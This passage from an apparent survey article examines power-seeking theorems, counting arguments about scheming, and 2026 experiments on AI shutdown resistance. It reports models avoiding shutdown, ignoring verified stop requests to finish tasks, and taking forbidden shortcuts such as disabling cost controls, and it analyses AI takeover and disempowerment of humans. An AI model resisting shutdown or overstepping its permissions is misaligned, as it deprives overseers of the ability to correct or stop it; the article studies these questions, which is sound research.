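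Krakovna and Kramár assume that the environment is finite, rewards are never negative, the agent cares enough about the distant future, and none of the states it can now reach appeared in training. They also assume that the agent has learned a goal, and that training picks this goal *uniformly at random* from those compatible with the training data. The forecast depends most on this last assumption. Learning algorithms have inductive biases, meaning that they settle on some solutions much more readily than on others that fit the data equally well. A strong enough bias towards goals that permit shutdown would make the agent likely to accept shutdown, even if most of the compatible goals favour avoiding it.

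Turner objected that the assumptions fail for the networks he cared about, including language models. Krakovna answered that the work was about standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover language models.

Turner also cited an experiment in which a network learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. The compatible set barely constrains what the agent does in new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so a random member of the set would probably ignore both the cheese and the corner. The real network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, as Turner had predicted from what training had reinforced. Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict how a network will generalise, but maintained that it can predict a tendency to seek power.

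They disagreed more about the argument than about its conclusion. Turner, too, expected agents with learned goals to show instrumental convergence, but thought this proof gave no valid reason to expect it. In the same discussion, he said he regretted the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers.

### Counting goals and counting functions

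In a memo from March 2024, Turner joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He was mainly criticising an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out a version of the argument, which says that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

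Turner replied with an argument from an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get every training example right. Nearly all of them give wrong answers almost everywhere else. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems, but networks do learn to add numbers they have never seen.

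The same objection applies to the power-seeking theorems if someone uses them to forecast the results of training. A majority within an orbit doesn't measure how likely training is to produce each member. But the analogy removes a reason to expect power-seeking without giving a reason to expect the opposite. Turner accepted this, and wrote that the memo was not an argument that alignment is easy.

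Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own counting arguments had always been about parameterizations (settings of a network's weights) or about a theoretical prior that favours short computer programs. Counting weight settings is more relevant because training searches through them, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Turner accepted that the share of weight space leading to each behaviour was a better thing to measure, but replied that nobody understands weight space well enough to estimate it, as Hubinger had agreed. Without that estimate, Hubinger's argument does not yet support a forecast.

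Turner still defends the mathematics and thinks the 2022 paper's results are informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, for example by how many diamonds each plan would yield. These agents could include a trained network that plans with internal goals, even if those goals differ from the reward used in training.

The memo also left out systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on rewards for achieving outcomes, Turner replied that this could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce it. Developers now use language models as agents that write software and carry out long tasks, so the memo excludes much of what people want to know about.

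### Tests on trained models

Researchers have begun to test such agents directly, though the results depend heavily on how clear the instructions are. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But when researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, all three complied.

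In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to separate the motive from such confusion. They built seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent can keep a training run going by disabling the cost controls that would shut it down. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall with another team's credits. Ten models each did eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

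In the most informative comparison, between two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. When the rules forbade the shortcut, blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs in which models took it from 4 to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

So usefulness affects what these models do, which supports part of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. But the shortcuts helped with whichever task the user had assigned, and several were not standard examples of power-seeking. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that their results don't show convergence across different final goals.

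*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of 150 coding and computer tasks. It tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, a total of 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

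When the models had no way to verify the request, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23% instead of zero. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be reasonable suspicion of forged instructions. Suspicion can't explain all of it, because some models carried on even after confirming the signature, and their stated reason was often to finish the task.

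Low rates like these don't refute the theorems, which allow a particular goal to favour shutdown as long as enough of its rearranged versions do not. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the goals those models learn may well be among the minority that favour shutdown. High rates wouldn't confirm the theorems either, since a model can refuse to stop because it distrusts a message or has nearly finished, without comparing the outcomes it could reach by staying on. A more direct test of the 2022 theory would train the same system many times, swap the rewards between outcomes each time, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Turner has suggested doing this in simulated environments. The 2026 studies test finished models, each produced by a single course of training.

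## Whether seeking POWER means taking resources or control from people (2021–2026)

At the end of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They extrapolate this from the shutdown results. They also write that they "do not yet formally understand" whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

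The theorems can't show whether seeking POWER means taking resources or control from people, because each environment contains only one agent. Any people in it are part of the rules that determine which state follows each action, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. They have no goals or POWER of their own in the model, so it can't represent them losing any.

### Power to achieve goals and power over people

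POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve goals. People who worry about AI usually have in mind power *over* others, and an agent can have one without the other. A castaway who learns to make fire can achieve more than before but has no more power over anyone.

Tarsney gives an example in which several people each have complete power over the same thing. A group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each of them can therefore get any pizza without reducing the others' ability to do the same. This is impossible when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting a contested outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

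Whether an AI's power comes at people's expense depends partly on whether its aims conflict with theirs. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that a conflict could arise if an AI competes with people for resources they rely on, or disempowers them so that they can't interfere with its goals. They add that people might hand over power voluntarily, for instance by letting AI systems control military drones. In that case, people would lose control without any AI having sought it.

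### Two agents on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents moving around the same grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. Harris and simonsdsuo then froze the human's policies and let the AI learn the best response to each. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed while it learns.

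The AI's POWER is the average reward it earns with these best responses. The human's POWER is the average reward the human still earns with the frozen policies once the AI has learned to respond to them.

One experiment on a three-by-three grid varied how often a human agent and an AI agent had the same reward function. The rest of the time, their reward functions were unrelated. The experiment measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across every pair of positions. When their goals were always identical, the correlation was 1. In that case, the human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI could pursue their shared goal more effectively.

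When the goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, so positions good for the AI tended to be bad for the human. The correlation rose to zero when the two shared a goal about a fifth of the time.

The next experiments used a maze with 31 open squares and tested only agents with unrelated goals. In one version the agents could share a square. In the other they couldn't, so they could block each other. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER in each version.

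| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the short-sighted agents' interests slightly less opposed, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. It made farsighted agents' interests more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human's POWER was much lower. As Harris and simonsdsuo raised the discount rate, evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

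The trap is the clearest case in this work of an agent gaining POWER by controlling someone else, but the result depends a good deal on the set-up. Rewards depend on the *pair* of positions, so a random goal for the AI concerns the human's location as much as its own. Controlling where the human goes is obviously useful to an AI with such goals. An AI that cared only about its own position would have less reason to control the human, unless the human was in its way.

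When the agents could share a square, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood. The AI gained from being in a good position, and the human lost as a side effect. Some of that loss comes from the frozen policies, since the human never learns to respond to the AI. The correlations compare positions and do not measure how often an AI would move to one that harms the human. Harris and simonsdsuo regard the results as existence proofs based on a few examples.

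### Agents with random desires

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow considers what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, without tying the question to a particular environment. Thorstad (2024) reports in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such an agent has only a few general tendencies: to keep its options open, preserve its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance.

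The tendency to keep options open agrees with the 2021 theorems. But Gallow argues that disempowering people may close options, for example because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards preserving options from a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain.

These considerations can conflict. Suppose a very farsighted AI can take control from people now and then choose among five final outcomes. If it leaves them in control, it can later choose among ten, because some outcomes need their cooperation, but they might switch it off first. The AI's rewards for all the outcomes, including being switched off, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

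Taking control gives the AI POWER of 5/6, or 0.83. Leaving people in control gives 10/11, or 0.91, if they never switch it off, and 1/2 if they always do. Leaving them in control therefore gives more POWER when the chance of being switched off is below about 19%, and less when it is above that. Seeking POWER can favour either choice, depending on how useful people are to the AI and how likely they are to stop it.

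Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results assume desires sampled at random from all possible desires, whereas developers' intentions and training will constrain the goals of real systems. The same limit applies to the theorems, and Bales and colleagues recommend that both sides pay more attention to which goals future systems are likely to have. A random agent might not tend to disempower people even though the agents that developers build do, or the reverse.

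### Ranking options without knowing the goal

To preserve what is right in the idea that power is generally useful, Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree that ends in one of several final outcomes. Each plan open to the agent gives a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for those outcomes. One position gives more power than another if the agent can choose from a larger set of lotteries from that position, and Tarsney examines four precise definitions of "larger".

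In the simplest case, the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and at least one more. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, where every way of swapping utilities between outcomes is equally likely. This agent is more likely to choose the stronger position.

A stricter definition requires the stronger position to extend the set of lotteries in every direction. Extra money might do this if it raised the chance of success at anything the agent could want. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it will then certainly choose the stronger position, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there. The other two definitions give weaker guarantees because they let the analyst relabel outcomes before comparing positions, much as the 2021 theorems do.

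With some idealisation, survival fits the simplest definition of power. A living agent can, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, and it can also do other things. Gallow objects that one can define power so that it is useful by definition, which makes its usefulness uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that the first results are elementary. The more serious limitation is that they rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

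Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two positions with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

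An agent that finds one outcome worthless and the others perfect does better in the position that lets it rule out an outcome, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome does better in the position that lets it make an outcome more likely, because its chance of getting the one it wants is 1/4 there and 1/9 in the other. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether agents value most outcomes or only a few.

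POWER avoids this problem only because the modeller has already chosen a distribution of goals. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average optimal value is about 0.55 for ruling out an outcome and 0.57 for boosting one. If exactly one outcome is bad and the rest are perfect, ruling one out has the higher value.

Tarsney's conclusion changes for agents that have a realistic chance of *absolute* power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximiser, including one whose goals are easy to satisfy, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If people have conflicting aims and won't give way, an AI with such power must also be able to overrule them, which brings power to achieve goals much closer to power over others.

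An agent can want absolute power without trying to get it, though. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present prospects are worth 0.6. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60%. If its present prospects are worth only 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

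### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophic power

David Thorstad criticises the step from these results to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. He points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that an agent may want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently.

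The bank example doesn't quite fit the theorems. In them, a reward function represents everything the agent wants, so it already includes any scruple against robbery, provided the states record whether a robbery has happened. An optimal agent then takes the best option, however small its advantage. The risk of robbery therefore depends on how likely an AI's reward function is to penalize robbery enough to outweigh the gain.

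Thorstad first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. He thinks the natural way to use them is to argue that an AI already pursuing catastrophic goals would resist shutdown. That argument would answer people who say we could just switch such an AI off, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to have catastrophic goals.

Corollary 6.14, the shutdown result, is broader than this reading suggests, because it also covers harmless goals. An AI whose only goal is to save whales may do better by staying on. But Thorstad is right that the corollary doesn't determine how much control the AI would take from people, or whether it would need to take any. The AI might avoid shutdown by remaining useful.

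The best reply is that an AI that prevents its operators from switching it off has already taken an important kind of control from them, which they need to correct its other mistakes. If they kept trying to regain it, the AI might have reason to weaken them further. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if an AI saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown, but the theorems don't establish that an AI would see it that way.

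The 2024 version of Thorstad's paper adds an objection he calls the wise fool problem. Agents in these models are clever enough to defeat humanity, but he thinks their psychology is too simple for them to see why they shouldn't. This objection is less persuasive against the 2021 theorems, which describe the best policy for a given reward function and assume nothing about how the agent thinks. The theorems still cover an agent with a sophisticated grasp of ethics if some reward function over the states describes what it wants.

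### Dreamland

Thorstad's second charge uses an environment from the 2021 paper. The agent can shut down, enter the left room, or enter the right room, and it can't return after choosing. Each room has an entrance and two other states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these two states. In the left room, it can stay in only one, but it can move back and forth between them. The theorems favour both rooms over shutdown because shutdown offers only one state.

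Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough and the agent can also stay in each of its states, Dreamland contains a copy of every option available in the rooms. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as entering either room.

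In the earlier example with three terminal states (shutdown, A and B), shutdown is best for a third of the possible orders. If a Dreamland of 18 states replaces shutdown, there are 20 states where the agent can stay. As long as no two rewards are equal, the best state is in Dreamland for 18/20, or 90%, of each orbit. The share is higher because the modeller has added more ways to do nothing of importance, not because anything harmful has become less attractive.

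Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner with two bad choices. If AIs would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated AI would see that the states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result about shutdown is unreliable too.

The first of these has a good answer. In Thorstad's example, an agent in one of the rooms can't do what it could have done in Dreamland. A real AI can usually count sheep without entering Dreamland. If its options outside include an exact copy of those in Dreamland, as well as many others, the theorems favour staying out. Dreamland therefore works as a safety measure only if developers can make it offer more options than the rest of the world does, which is much harder in practice than in a diagram.

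The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer and is closely related to Ofer's objection that POWER depends on how finely one describes states. Turner replied that an agent's architecture fixes its states, which would determine how many states Dreamland has for a given AI. But an AI can represent two states separately and still value them equally, and the theorems count reward functions that treat all such states as unrelated. The theorems still hold in Dreamland, but the example is another reason not to treat their majorities as forecasts.

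### Whether rearranged values matter

Thorstad's third charge concerns the rearrangements themselves. An agent in the original environment might have the reward function (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), whose entries are its rewards for shutdown, the starting point, the three states on the left and the three on the right. The table leaves out the rewards for the starting point and both entrances, which are 0 in every case it covers.

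| Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Where a farsighted agent goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Left |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | Right |

The top row is the agent's actual reward function, and the other two rows are rearrangements that Thorstad gives. The eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them (19%) and ties for best in 149 (9%). In the other 1,210 (72%), the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

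But the agent in the top row shuts down. As Thorstad says, it maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. The other 1,679 arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorems don't model how agents acquire their values.

Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't make it likely that he could have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts. A crime is the best option in 18 of them, but adding these options hardly changes the chance that someone with his upbringing becomes a criminal.

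This doesn't contradict the 2021 paper, which acknowledges that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and Turner has since rejected counting arguments as forecasts. The best reply is a reason why training might leave the agent with a rearranged goal. Krakovna and Kramár try to give one by arguing that training can't distinguish between goals that differ only in states the agent never reached during training. On that view, the old lady is a misleading example because ordinary upbringing teaches people a great deal about robbery, whereas an AI may have had no comparable training for a situation in which it could take control from people.

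Thorstad answers that capable systems trained on a very wide range of material will generalise much better than the simple agents in the standard examples of learned goals going wrong. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand such instructions better than a crude reward maximiser would. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could gain by taking control, because GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing in a hypothetical case.

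Tarsney offers a more limited defence. If we know almost nothing about an AI's final goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general usefulness of power can still make the AI more likely to seek power than to avoid it. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney gives no argument that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. Thorstad objects that developers can know a good deal about an AI's goals because they choose how to train it.
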